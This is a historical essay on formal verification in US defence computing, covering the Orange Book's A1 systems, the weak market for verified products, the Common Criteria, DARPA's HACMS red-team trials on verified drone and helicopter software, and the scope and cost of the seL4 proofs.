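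The Orange Book also lacked explicit requirements for protection against denial of service, an omission Schaefer recalls having to defend. Nibaldi had wanted some protection of this kind from level 2 upwards, including limits that stopped one user from monopolising the processor. Testers of B and A systems did have to make sure that no program could leave the trusted part of the system unable to respond to other users. But mission assurance is about whether the computer keeps working, and this testing fell far short of a proof that it would.

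### How two systems reached A1

An A1 developer had to use one of the three verification systems on the centre's list of endorsed tools. Donald Good's group at the University of Texas had built Gypsy, which was used for the Encrypted Packet Interface. SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology (HDM) came out of PSOS and included a specification language called SPECIAL. The System Development Corporation (SDC), a Californian contractor that had begun as part of Rand, supplied the Formal Development Methodology (FDM).

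Endorsement had drawbacks as well as benefits for the people who built these tools. They had to convert the tools to run on Multics, the large time-sharing system the centre used, just as computing was moving to stand-alone machines. Walker, who had spent years promoting verification from inside the Pentagon, complained that the conversions "burned up everybody's energy" without advancing the technology, and that the government then restricted who could use the results.

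SCOMP became the first A1 system in 1985. Terry Benzel, writing that year, said that the tools were often very slow, hard to use and unable to process a complex specification completely. In many places the team had to do tedious analysis by hand. Some of SCOMP's trusted programs outside the kernel had to handle information from several security levels at once. Schaefer says that nobody could verify such programs directly against the rules on information flow, even if they worked exactly as specified.

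The evaluators had trouble deciding when they had checked enough. Schaefer writes that the evaluations of SCOMP and a B2 version of Multics found real technical faults, which the developers corrected, but that arguments over what the criteria meant took up a great deal of time. He eventually pressed the centre's senior managers to break a stalemate over an A1 product, because the evaluators had too little guidance to tell whether they had any checks left to do.

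The other system, SDC's Blacker, was a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network. SDC had learned from bad experiences on earlier projects such as Autodin II. Clark Weissman, who led much of the company's security work, told Garrel Pottinger that SDC had first given formal specifications to ordinary programmers, who treated them as code and could not understand them, let alone prove anything about them.

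SDC then gave the job to a separate team of skilled mathematicians. The mathematicians and the programmers were soon racing to finish first, "and code won". The programmers departed from the detailed design without updating it, and the mathematicians ended up deriving the formal specification from the finished code. Weissman called this "a terrible form of 'reverse engineering'". A proof about such a specification may still reveal a flaw, but only after the programmers have built it into the product.

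SDC made its programmers and mathematicians work together on Blacker, which began in 1984. The programmers took classes in the formal notation, and the mathematicians learned the programming tools. The mathematicians also had to check the design documents and later the code, which helped them find problems early. On average, they wrote and proved each specification about three times before it had enough detail to be useful without making the proofs unmanageable. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991.

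Blacker was meant to secure the network through encryption as well as access rules. SDC considered a security policy that would cover both, but decided that this went beyond what A1 required and beyond the state of the art. The team therefore checked the design against the Bell–LaPadula model and did no equivalent proof for the encryption functions.

### A travesty or a good investment?

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, whose theorem prover SRI had used in its early verification work, attacked design proof in 1985. They wrote that a program with a verified design should not be trusted until someone had shown that the running program implemented the design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and an unrelated team wrote the specifications, and they said the government was paying for several. Boyer and Moore called the exercise a "travesty of mathematical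 proof", though its defenders claimed that it at least produced better documentation.

Peter Neumann, who had worked on PSOS with Boyer, took the opposite view in a 1994 interview. He considered it unrealistic to prove everything from the hardware up to the application, because the vendor would have moved on three or four versions by the time anyone finished. He also thought code proofs were "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong". In his view, the quickest benefit came from discovering that a design was no good.

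Boyer and Moore are right that proving a design obeys the security model implies nothing about a program unless the program matches the design, so SCOMP's developers had not proved SCOMP secure. Their argument is a weaker reason to distrust A1 systems altogether, because tests, inspections and a simple structure can also justify trust, and A1 required all three. An A1 system probably deserved more trust than a B3 system built with equal care, even if nobody could say how much more.

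Neumann is right that proving code matches a bad specification would not fix the specification. His argument is strongest for failed proofs, which can show the designer where the leak is. But the centre gave ratings for successful proofs, and for those the gap between design and code matters a great deal. His approach also needs the design to come before the program, which SDC at first could not manage. The Blacker project partly supports him because having mathematicians on it did uncover problems early, but Weissman gave much of the credit to "burned eyeballs".

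The two sides were partly answering different questions. Neumann had a good case for funding design proofs, although Boyer and Moore also had good reason not to accept them as proof that a product was secure.

### When the certifier defines success

For an A1 rating, the Department of Defense required verification evidence "consistent with that provided within the state-of-the-art" of whichever endorsed tool the developer used. If that tool could not handle part of a specification, the developer could use informal methods there and still earn the rating, as Honeywell did. Mathematicians would consider that part unproved, but the centre could accept the other evidence and put the product in the division called "Verified Protection".

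The centre had unusual power over what counted as proof. It wrote the criteria, chose the tools, sponsored research and graded the results, and it needed a top class that some manufacturer could reach. There is no sign of deceit. The full name of class A1 was "Verified Design", and the standard stated plainly that the link from the design to the code was informal. Schaefer recalls that researchers had already made a similar change, from calling systems "secure" to calling them "trusted", partly because they could not rule out covert channels.

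The rating scale existed to spare buyers the technical details. Walker defended it on those grounds, saying that people knew how to use a B2 rating without understanding what it was based on. A procurement officer who relied on a rating in that way would have had no reason to ask whether "verified" referred to the design or the program.

Lowering the requirement gave Honeywell and SDC a target they could hit, whereas A2 would have been an empty class. The centre's evaluators added demands over the years through their interpretations of the criteria, but the requirement never moved from design proof to code proof. MacKenzie and Pottinger found that design proof was no more common in the mid-1990s than a decade earlier. Lack of demand partly explains this, but a manufacturer that had reached A1 also had no higher rating to work towards.

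Orange Book certificates are a poor measure of what the agencies' money achieved. SCOMP and Blacker both reached the highest class, which did not require any proofs about their code.

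## Why agencies that funded verification bought few verified systems

MacKenzie and Pottinger report that Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP across all customers, including the Defense Department, and never broke even. DARPA had helped pay for its development, and the department had written the standard under which SCOMP became the first product to reach A1, the class that required a verified design.

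A sponsor can support a technology by funding research, setting a product standard, or buying the products. The security agencies funded a lot of verification research and set an influential standard, but they bought very few verified products. Grants can train researchers and produce tools, which is much of what the argument from precedent requires. But a company won't keep a verification team for long without customers, so the lack of buyers limited how much of the research reached systems in use.

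Most manufacturers never tried for the top classes. Lipner gives yearly figures for Orange Book evaluations, and between 1984 and 1998 they add up to this:

| Class | Completed evaluations |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

Of the 76 evaluations, 60 were at C2 or B1, levels that did not require design verification. The total includes repeat evaluations of new product versions. The Computer Security Center had expected manufacturers to enter at C2 and then move up, but Smith (2013) found that very few products changed their assurance level between 1984 and 2006.

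### The Air Force pulls out

The 1972 Air Force panel expected the government to be the customer. Its plan followed the usual path for military technology, in which the government pays for research, writes a specification and invites companies to bid. Lipner finds it surprising in retrospect that the panel's report hardly mentioned the commercial computer industry, which treated the government as one customer among many.

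The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon needed a secure system urgently, so it bought the best one available and did not wait for a proof. This was Honeywell's Multics, with additions that enforced the Bell–LaPadula rules. It had no security kernel and nobody had verified it, but it was good enough for a data centre where some users were cleared only to secret and some data was top secret.

Schell meanwhile organised Project Guardian, in which Honeywell, MIT and MITRE were to rebuild Multics around a security kernel with money from the Air Force, DARPA and Honeywell. SCOMP began as part of this project, as a small secure computer meant to connect users' terminals to the main computer.

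The funding collapsed in 1976, when the new Multics was still in early design, and nobody ever finished the system. Some senior Air Force executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, according to Lipner, and headquarters had never fully supported the project. MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest that Schell's superiors may also have doubted whether one service should pay to solve a problem the whole Defense Department shared. Without their backing, support in Congress weakened too. These reasons concerned budgets and responsibilities, and they would have applied however well the proofs were going.

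Research recovered fairly quickly from the 1976 cutoff, although George Jelen, an NSA officer who wrote a history of the period in 1985, thought the department had struggled to recover. Stephen Walker, then at DARPA, provided funding, and by the late 1970s DARPA was paying for all or part of at least four secure operating systems, including SCOMP, KVM/370 and the UCLA kernel. The NSA was paying for PSOS. The cutoff is therefore weak evidence that the agencies funded verification in bursts too short to develop a skilled workforce.

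The more lasting loss was the Air Force, a sponsor that also needed the product. It had an airlift to run and computers to replace, whereas DARPA mainly had a research budget.

Under the rating programme that Walker launched in 1978, manufacturers would develop secure products largely at their own expense. They disliked this less than building to government specifications, but they would have to invest before knowing whether the government wanted to buy.

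### A centre inside the NSA

The NSA was the obvious candidate to rate the products because it had decades of experience in communications security. In that field, its experts chose the technology, told companies exactly what to make, and insisted on security clearances and secrecy. Walker, who had worked at the NSA, summed up its attitude to industry as "I'll write you a contract", followed by orders to do everything the NSA's way. He wanted the rating centre to work in the open and to persuade companies instead of giving them orders.

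Walker first suggested an independent office inside the NSA, without success. Early in 1980 he began circulating a proposal for a federal centre at the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST, partly funded by the Department of Commerce. That August he explained it to the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman. When Walker reached the part about Commerce, Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the president to stop it. Then he calmed down and offered to support an office inside the NSA instead. Walker did not know that Inman had already agreed on this compromise in private with Walker's boss.

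The centre opened in 1981, chartered as "a separate and unique entity within the NSA". It became the National Computer Security Center in 1985, as the government tried to extend the centre's work beyond defence. In the same year the NSA merged its computer security and communications security functions. In 1990, less than ten years after the centre opened, the NSA absorbed its research and evaluation work, ending the separation that Walker had fought for.

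Walker's open approach let companies design what they liked but left them with the financial risk, a drawback that may not have been obvious at the time. Companies that worked for the NSA in the old way had to take orders, but they had contracts. The centre's tasks did not include buying systems, so a manufacturer with an A1 certificate still had to find its own customers.

### From slow proof to small market

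The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) paid for its VAX security kernel as a commercial product. It had the idea in 1981, finished a favourable feasibility study in 1982 and had a prototype running by 1984. Full testing at outside sites did not begin until late 1989. The work was slow partly because the A1 rating required so much proof, documentation and control over development. To guard against sabotage, the team kept its development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to DEC's network.

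Evaluation added to the delay, taking up five of the seven years between the start of Blacker's development and its A1 rating. Evaluators also had wide discretion. One entry in the online forum they shared with manufacturers defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By the mid-1980s evaluators were demanding design documents even for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book asked for little documentation at those levels. Lipner says companies hired people to write documents for the evaluators, and that these documents did nothing to guide the programmers.

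By the time a product was ready, its competitors had usually overtaken it. The VAX kernel ran on hardware that was near the end of its commercial life and was slow and expensive next to DEC's newest machines. DEC had left out support for Ethernet networking to save time, and potential customers complained. Many customers were also replacing time-sharing with individual workstations, which made a secure time-sharing system less useful. Manufacturers could not simply update a rated product, because each rating applied to one release of the software on particular hardware. The centre introduced a simpler procedure for revised versions in the late 1980s, but only for classes up to B1.

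A buyer could then choose between a rated system and something newer, cheaper and less secure. Government agencies often issued requests for proposals that seemed to demand strong security, but C. Bonneau, who told Garrel Pottinger about SCOMP's sales, recalled that these requirements "would be waived, watered down" later. As Faigin (2013) wrote in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, "people don't pay for invisible assurance". A waiver must have been easy to justify, because the savings were visible at once, while stronger security protected against a break-in that might never have happened anyway.

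When Honeywell decided to move SCOMP to newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would attract at most 5 per cent more customers than a B3 rating. If the new version had sold as well as the old one, that would have meant one or two extra machines. Honeywell stopped its formal work and aimed for B3. Since A1 added little to B3 except evidence, the estimate comes close to measuring customer demand for a proof.

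Low sales also raised the price of each copy, because few customers shared the cost of development. LOCK, a secure system that began at Honeywell and later belonged to a company called Secure Computing, gives an idea of the sums involved. Smith, who worked on it, counted 211,000 hours of labour on its trusted core. At 2,000 hours a year, that comes to about 105 person-years:

```
211,000 hours ÷    30 copies  ≈ 7,000 hours per copy
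211,000 hours ÷ 3,000 copies  ≈    70 hours per copy
```

If LOCK had sold only as well as SCOMP, the price of each copy would have had to cover three and a half person-years of work. That price drives more buyers away and makes another waiver more likely, which shrinks the market further.

People in the government knew about the problem. DARPA paid for the National Research Council's *Computers at risk* (1991), which concluded that manufacturers had little incentive to make systems more secure while demand remained inconsistent.

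### Did the VAX kernel have buyers?

The VAX kernel's field test succeeded, and its developers were confident it could earn an A1 rating, although they had never completed the formal specification of its design. Some of them also thought it had enough potential users, but Lipner, the manager in charge, disagreed. DEC cancelled the kernel in 1990 and never sold it. Lipner later told Pottinger that this was a better decision than "shipping the product and living with an unprofitable offering".

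The developers had spent years on the kernel and Lipner was explaining his own decision, so both sides had something to defend. But Lipner was hardly hostile to secure systems, since he had served on the 1972 panel and reviewed drafts of the Orange Book. A field test is also poor evidence of demand, because customers may be glad to try a system they would never pay for.

DEC's machine was slow and lacked Ethernet, so poor sales would not have shown that nobody wanted an A1 computer. DEC had plans to fix the kernel's weaknesses but could not convince itself that the market would ever repay the cost.

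Other manufacturers' decisions support Lipner's view. Honeywell had dropped formal verification from its next version of SCOMP. In the mid-1980s, IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, then gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company founded by Walker, instead of continuing to sell it. These companies had different products and long experience of selling to the government, and each decided that the market for a high rating was too small.

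IBM's decision also suggests that something besides proof put buyers off, because B2 did not require a verified design. One likely reason is that the military's access rules were awkward to use. Researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory tried them on a message system that handled several classification levels, and Lipner writes that the result was almost unusable. Banks and other businesses had no use for classification levels. They were content with the kinds of control in the C classes, and the low assurance of those classes did not worry them much.

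The government could create demand when it chose to. In 1987 a federal committee issued a policy requiring agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations in all classes rose from two or three a year in the 1980s to a peak of 17 in 1994. Most manufacturers put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, and it became hard for agencies to buy a commercial operating system that had not had one.

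It is less clear how much this improved security. One participant in the evaluations, commenting on Faigin's article, said that the slogan did nothing to provide assurance and that many products earned their ratings in configurations too restricted for real use. As of 1996, for example, Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive.

A similar rule would have been much harder to apply to A1, because C2 mostly required features that manufacturers could add to existing products, whereas in 1987 SCOMP was the only A1 operating system for sale. Lipner thinks the government was never a big enough market to change how manufacturers built their products, and he is probably right about general-purpose computers. But an agency could have promised to buy a fixed number of A1 systems for a few sensitive uses, which might have kept one or two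 suppliers in business.

### Secrecy and export controls

The agencies also made verified systems harder to study and sell. The NSA was secretive about its grants, and its staff usually had to conceal where they worked when they attended technical meetings. Clark Weissman presented a paper on Blacker at a conference in 1988, but the government withdrew permission to publish it, and it did not appear until 1992.

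Jelen saw a problem with applying this secrecy to verified systems. The details of a code machine can help an enemy, but publishing the design of a computer that is provably impossible to break into would not. The argument is weaker than it looks, because every kernel had covert channels and a published design could help an attacker find them. Blacker's developers compromised by leaving the formal specifications of the whole system unclassified, to encourage review by other experts, and classifying those of the individual devices as secret or higher.

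Secrecy probably did little to reduce sales, since most of the likely buyers worked for the government. It hurt research more, because other teams had to wait years to read about one of the few projects to complete an A1 design.

State Department export controls restricted foreign sales of operating systems rated B3 or A1. The VAX kernel's developers called the restrictions "extremely onerous" and expected to lose many sales, even to close NATO allies. The restrictions had a serious purpose, because computers that are hard to break into are also hard for American intelligence agencies to spy on. But a manufacturer that invested in better security could end up with fewer countries to sell to. This was one reason DEC expected a small market, though domestic sales were weak enough to worry it anyway.

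Similar restrictions applied to the centre's endorsed verification tools, in addition to the forced move to Multics. Walker compared such technologies to giant oak trees with vines growing around them. He complained to the NSA's managers that the people who should have been promoting the tools were killing them. Government sponsorship thus hurt some of the groups whose work it had funded.

The centre was, however, remarkably open by the NSA's standards. It published its criteria and discussed them with companies, and another of Faigin's commenters thought it would have had far less influence under the usual secrecy. The commenter who dismissed "C2 by '92" also called the Orange Book a great success in a different respect, because engineers who learned about security during evaluations took that knowledge with them when they changed jobs. This kind of benefit doesn't show up in sales figures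 and is hard to measure, and the people who remember it best are those who took part.

### The mail guard

The NSA did use at least one system that came out of an A1 project. The Standard Mail Guard ran on LOCK and passed email between classified networks and less classified ones. The developers carried out their proofs and tests and expected the NSA to pay for the A1 evaluation, because the guard was an NSA project. But the agency, Smith writes, was not "institutionally prepared to do that", and the guard never received its rating.

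The NSA adopted the guard anyway, because it accepted the developers' argument that the guard was secure. Smith had heard that some of the guards were still in military command centres around 2007. This suggests that an agency that had commissioned a high-assurance system and understood the evidence for it could be willing to use it without a certificate. Blacker also had the Defense Data Network as its intended user from the start, whereas the VAX kernel had to find customers on the open market.

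Even so, the NSA did not pay for a second version of the guard. The software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the agency did not want to repeat the work. According to Smith, it gave up on formal assurance and instead developed SELinux, a version of Linux with mandatory access rules.

A buyer might hesitate partly because, by Smith's own figures, the guard's testers found far more flaws over 90 days than its assurance team did. He argues that formal analysis finds what it is set up to find, and that a practical system has many important properties that nobody can specify formally. But the comparison covered every kind of flaw, including many unrelated to leaking secrets, which the assurance team was not looking for.

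Schell rejected Smith's statistics on LOCK. He told Smith they were completely different from what he had seen on other A1 projects, particularly Blacker, and concluded that LOCK's developers had not followed the A1 process correctly. He also argued that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch. Schell had more experience than almost anyone in the field, but he offered no documents to support his figures, whereas Smith had published his. Their disagreement over what the extra work had achieved was awkward for anyone who wanted to sell verified systems, since both men were experts.

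### The Common Criteria

The Orange Book's A classes combined strong evidence with the military's access rules, so a bank that wanted a proof about its ledger would have had to pay for classification labels as well. Critics in Europe, especially in Britain, thought combining them was a serious mistake. They also thought it made systems large, which helped explain why design proofs were so difficult. A customer with simpler needs might have been able to get a much smaller program verified.

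European governments therefore rated what a product did separately from how strong the evidence for it was. The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s, mostly followed the European approach. Its seven levels of evidence, called Evaluation Assurance Levels, run from EAL 1 to EAL 7, which calls for a formally verified design. Walker disliked the change because he thought customers who could pick and choose requirements would choose badly and "get hurt real bad".

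The new standard was a fairer test of the demand for proof, because customers could ask for strong evidence without the military's access rules. By 2013 evaluators were completing 200 to 300 Common Criteria evaluations a year, several times the Orange Book's total over 15 years, but Smith found "a depressingly small number" at the higher levels. The most common level was EAL 4, which some specialists consider barely tolerable. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that an EAL 4 evaluation cost $150,000 to $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months. Dropping the requirement for military features had evidently not been enough to make many customers pay for proof.

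Evaluation at the ordinary levels also lost support. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing security flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products turned out to be no more resistant to attack than others. The governments behind the Common Criteria eventually decided that detailed examinations, and the design documents they required, had brought no benefit. They moved to short lists of security features and tests that each feature worked. This is fair evidence against the paperwork but little evidence about formal verification, because few of the products had been formally verified.

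In March 2014 the US body that runs the scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features from then on. This ended US use of the kind of evaluation the Orange Book was written for. Seventeen countries still carried out Common Criteria evaluations, and another nine accepted the results. BAE Systems, a defence company, was still selling an updated SCOMP, which Lipner described as the only survivor of the high-assurance systems the Orange Book had tried to encourage.

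## HACMS: verified software on a quadcopter and a helicopter

In August 2012, DARPA began a new attempt to get verified software into military systems, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran until April 2017. Fisher and colleagues, who managed it, started from the premise that formal methods could make systems far more secure than normal by eliminating many of the bugs that attackers exploit.

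The tools had improved greatly since the 1970s. Many questions about a program can be reduced to whether some combination of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. Daniel Le Berre and colleagues ran the best solvers for such formulas from 2002 to 2011 on the same computer. The best solver from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 problems, and the best from 2011 needed about 40 seconds, a 25-fold gain from better software alone. Proof tools had also become usable by people other than their inventors.

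Vehicles were an obvious place to try this because in 2011 Tadayoshi Kohno, Stefan Savage and their colleagues had taken over an ordinary car's software without touching the car. One of their four methods was a music file that played normally on a PC but exploited a bug in the car's CD player.

### Attackers with the source code

HACMS assumed that attackers knew everything about a vehicle, including its design and source code, but could not physically reach it. Fisher and colleagues chose remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. They also assumed that the hardware worked correctly, which kept the programme to a manageable size.

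*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes two more assumptions the aircraft's developers made. The first was that attackers can always jam a radio link, so nobody could guarantee that a command would arrive. The second was that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, because it would be a mistake to decide in advance what the military may do with its own aircraft. The specification therefore treated every command from a legitimate operator as good.

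DARPA organised the work around pairs of vehicles. The "Air Team" had a hobbyist's quadcopter, which every researcher could take apart, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Only people with ties to Boeing could work on the helicopter, so the researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. A second team did the same with a small ground robot and an army truck. According to *SMACCM*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, the Air Team's share of the programme cost $18 million over four and a half years.

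A red team (specialists hired to test a system by attacking it) began with six weeks of access to the original vehicles. The programme then ran in three 18-month phases, each ending with another assessment. Aviation Today (2016) identified the attackers as staff of Draper, a research firm, and AIS, a security-testing company. The red team also checked that each vehicle still did its job.

In the first assessment, the red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. They broke into the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory faults in components from other suppliers.

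### Rewriting the quadcopter

In the first phase, the Air Team replaced most of the quadcopter's software. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, wrote a programming language called Ivory that makes certain mistakes impossible. For example, its arrays have a fixed length, and the language does not allow arithmetic on memory addresses. By the end of the phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. It could hold its height and direction, but only about 80% of its satellite navigation worked.

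The team proved three properties of the whole system:

- it is memory safe, so an attacker cannot use an oversized or malformed input to overwrite parts of memory that the program should not touch;
- it drops every message that is malformed or that it cannot authenticate;
- every authentic, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter eventually leads to action by the motor controller.

A quadcopter that ignored all messages would satisfy the second property but not the third. The third property guarantees that the system will keep responding to its users, a kind of guarantee that the Orange Book never required anyone to prove. This version is modest because "eventually" sets no deadline, so a command to avoid a tree could take effect a minute late without violating it.

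These properties also give little assurance that the quadcopter flies well. Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, note that Ivory alone gives assurance that a program is robust and will not crash, but not that it computes the right thing. A quadcopter that turned left on every command to turn right could have all three properties. "High-assurance code" here meant a much weaker guarantee than the full correctness that the seL4 team had proved for its kernel.

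Nobody could have proved 80,000 lines in one piece, so the team gave each component a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. A simplified example would be:

```
decryption:   guarantees  every command it passes on is authentic
navigation:   assumes     every command it receives is authentic
              guarantees  every course change follows an authentic command
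```

If decryption is the only route into navigation, every course change follows an authentic command. A tool called AGREE automatically checks this kind of reasoning for any number of layers. It assumes that the contracts of the lowest-level components hold, so somebody has to check those by other means, which could include ordinary testing.

In the Orange Book's terms, much of the quadcopter therefore had a design proof, but the link between the design and the code varied from one component to the next. SDC's programmers had departed from the design without updating it, and HACMS dealt with this problem better. Another tool generated the code that connected the components, along with the system's configuration, directly from the design model. Most of that tool was unverified, but programmers could no longer depart from the design by accident.

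The red team spent six weeks on the new quadcopter and failed to break in. The team probably did not fail for lack of skill, a possibility Schell had warned about, because it had just broken into every original vehicle. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from proof, because DARPA had no comparison vehicle that engineers had rewritten with equal care but without proofs. The original quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, and adding encryption alone would have stopped some of the first attacks.

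### Administrator rights in the camera partition

The second phase tested something that encryption could not explain. Few manufacturers can replace all of a vehicle's software, so the team deliberately added some that it did not trust, a camera application running on an ordinary copy of Linux. The quadcopter now had two computers, as the helicopter did. One flew the aircraft, and the other, the mission computer, handled communications and the camera. On the mission computer, seL4 kept Linux in a partition of its own:

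```
ground station  <-->  cryptography  <-->  flight computer
                           ^
                           |
                           v
                  Linux (camera, Wi-Fi)
```

The Air Team then gave the red team administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded. To affect the flight from there, an attacker needs to get a command to the flight computer. The only route is through the cryptography component, which forwards only authenticated commands. Forging one requires a secret key, and the key is in memory that seL4 does not let Linux read. The attacker is left with the camera. (This argument takes for granted that the cryptography component itself works.)

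After six weeks the red team had not broken out of the partition or disrupted either aircraft's operation. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a video of an attack on a quadcopter with conventional software. The attackers got in through an unpatched flaw in the camera, overwrote the encryption keys and flew the quadcopter back to their own base. The comparison shows the value of partitions but not how much was gained by proving them correct, since an unverified kernel might also have contained the attackers.

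Boeing's helicopter was a bigger job, with 87,000 lines of C++ on its original mission computer. The engineers did not try to verify all that. In simplified form, they took these steps:

1. They ran the existing software, Linux included, as a guest on top of seL4. This added no security but made the next steps possible.
2. They divided it into several guests with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the most important parts, such as communications and cryptography, to run directly on seL4, and left the camera on Linux.
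4. They worked out what the arrangement as a whole could guarantee.

DARPA's John Launchbury called this a "seismic security retrofit", by analogy with putting earthquake-proof foundations under an old building. Boeing's staff did most of the work, with some help from the researchers. This is probably the programme's best evidence that verified software can be useful to engineers who could not have verified it themselves. In the test flight, the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

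Some of the helicopter's software remained unverified. Its flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because of the computer's hardware. Cofer and colleagues thought this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

### Which aircraft did the red team attack in flight?

Published accounts of the most dramatic test seem to disagree about which aircraft was attacked. Fisher and colleagues describe an attack on the quadcopter at the end of the second phase, launched from its camera partition during flight. The attack destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight controls. DARPA's *HACMS*, a later case study, describes an attack on the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, and says the programme was confident enough to risk their lives.

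The quadcopter demonstration and the helicopter flight almost certainly both happened. Trustworthy Systems' list of events includes the quadcopter demonstration in August 2015, with a copy of Linux on board for the red team to attack. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* dates the helicopter flight to February 2017, near a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and Cofer and colleagues confirm that both aircraft withstood attacks in the air. Fisher and colleagues don't mention a flight, but the attacks they describe at the end of the third phase match those on the helicopter.

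The number of pilots is less certain. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions only "the safety pilot", who never touched the controls. A second pilot may have been aboard, since the helicopter has room for one. DARPA may also have conflated two flights, because it reports that the pilots said the new software felt no different, and Fisher and colleagues place a similar observation in the second phase.

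The helicopter faced two attacks. In one, malware from an infected device in the USB data-logging socket tried to spread from the logging software and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to change the route to send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Both failed against the final software. These flights showed that DARPA trusted its results, but the six-week assessments are better evidence of security because they let the attackers search for vulnerabilities themselves.

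By then the helicopter also had a geofencing defence, a small program that monitors the aircraft's position and overrides everything else if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. The team proved this program functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. It works whether the cause is an attacker or a bug, so it serves safety as much as security. This working example, paid for by a defence agency, supports the looser reading of premise 3, that the same methods serve both.

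Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final report, which described the vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack" to a degree rare even in systems already in use. The team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components. The qualifier "most" is fair, because the programme had excluded some attacks from its scope at the start.

### What the seL4 proof covers

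The red team's failure to leave the camera partition depended on seL4, so it matters what the seL4 team had proved. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain of proofs, each showing that a more detailed version of the kernel does nothing that the version above it forbids:

```
behaviours of the machine code
    ⊆  behaviours of the C code
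    ⊆  behaviours of the detailed design
    ⊆  behaviours that the specification allows
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". If no behaviour the specification allows crashes the kernel, the machine code cannot crash it either. This is the kind of code proof that was abandoned when class A2 was removed from the Orange Book, and it extends to the machine code.

The team spent most of its effort on invariants, conditions that must hold before and after everything the kernel does, and proved more than 150 of them. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected kind. Deleting an object could easily break that invariant, since another part of the kernel might still refer to the object, so the team needed several more invariants to show that no such reference remained.

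The chain reduced the work needed for some security proofs. To show that a program can never alter data without permission, the team only had to reason about the short specification, because the result carried over to the code. This took about seven person-months, roughly a tenth of the team's estimate for a direct proof about the code.

Secrecy was harder to prove, for a reason McLean would have recognised. If a specification lets the kernel return any number at some point, a kernel that returns another program's password there satisfies it, because the password is stored as a number. The leak appears only when someone compares runs with different passwords. The team therefore spent 18.5 person-months removing such free choices from the specification, then another 20.4 on the secrecy proofs.

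Early users, mostly on student projects, had found 16 defects in the kernel's C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing mistakes or missed updates, and some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The comparison overstates proof's advantage a little, since a professional test team would surely have found more than 16.

The proofs assume that the hardware, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly and the management of the processor's caches are correct. The secrecy proofs also do not cover timing or any hidden channel in hardware that the model does not describe.

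The proofs gave good reason to expect the partitions on the HACMS vehicles to hold, and they did hold, but DARPA's claim that attackers in the camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" there is too strong. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole system as informal. As of 2018, the full set of proofs applied to one family of ARM processors. When seL4 ran on ARM with the features needed to host a guest such as Linux, as it did on the quadcopter, only the functional correctness proof was up to date. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, which the proofs did not cover.

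### The price of a verified line

Klein and colleagues recorded the effort in detail:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Proving that the C code meets them | 11 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving an optimised message path | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Checking the machine code | 2 |
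| Modelling permissions, to set up systems correctly | 2 |

The total is about 31 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of C. Fisher and colleagues give 480,000 lines for the correctness proof, but this is a mistake, because Klein and colleagues use that number for all the proofs and specifications together. Gernot Heiser, a member of the team, counts 165,000 handwritten lines for the original correctness proof in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog, microkerneldude.

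seL4's rate of about 3.6 verified lines a day counts all 10,000 lines of C and only the 11 person-years of proving. Trustworthy Systems puts the C code that the original proof covered at 7,500 lines, because it left out the start-up code, and this lowers the rate:

```
7,500 lines ÷ (11 person-years × 250 days)  ≈  2.7 lines a day
7,500 lines ÷ (20 person-years × 250 days)  =  1.5 lines a day, with the tools
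```

Young and McHugh estimated two to six lines a day for the 1980s, so by this measure a generation of better tools had not raised productivity.

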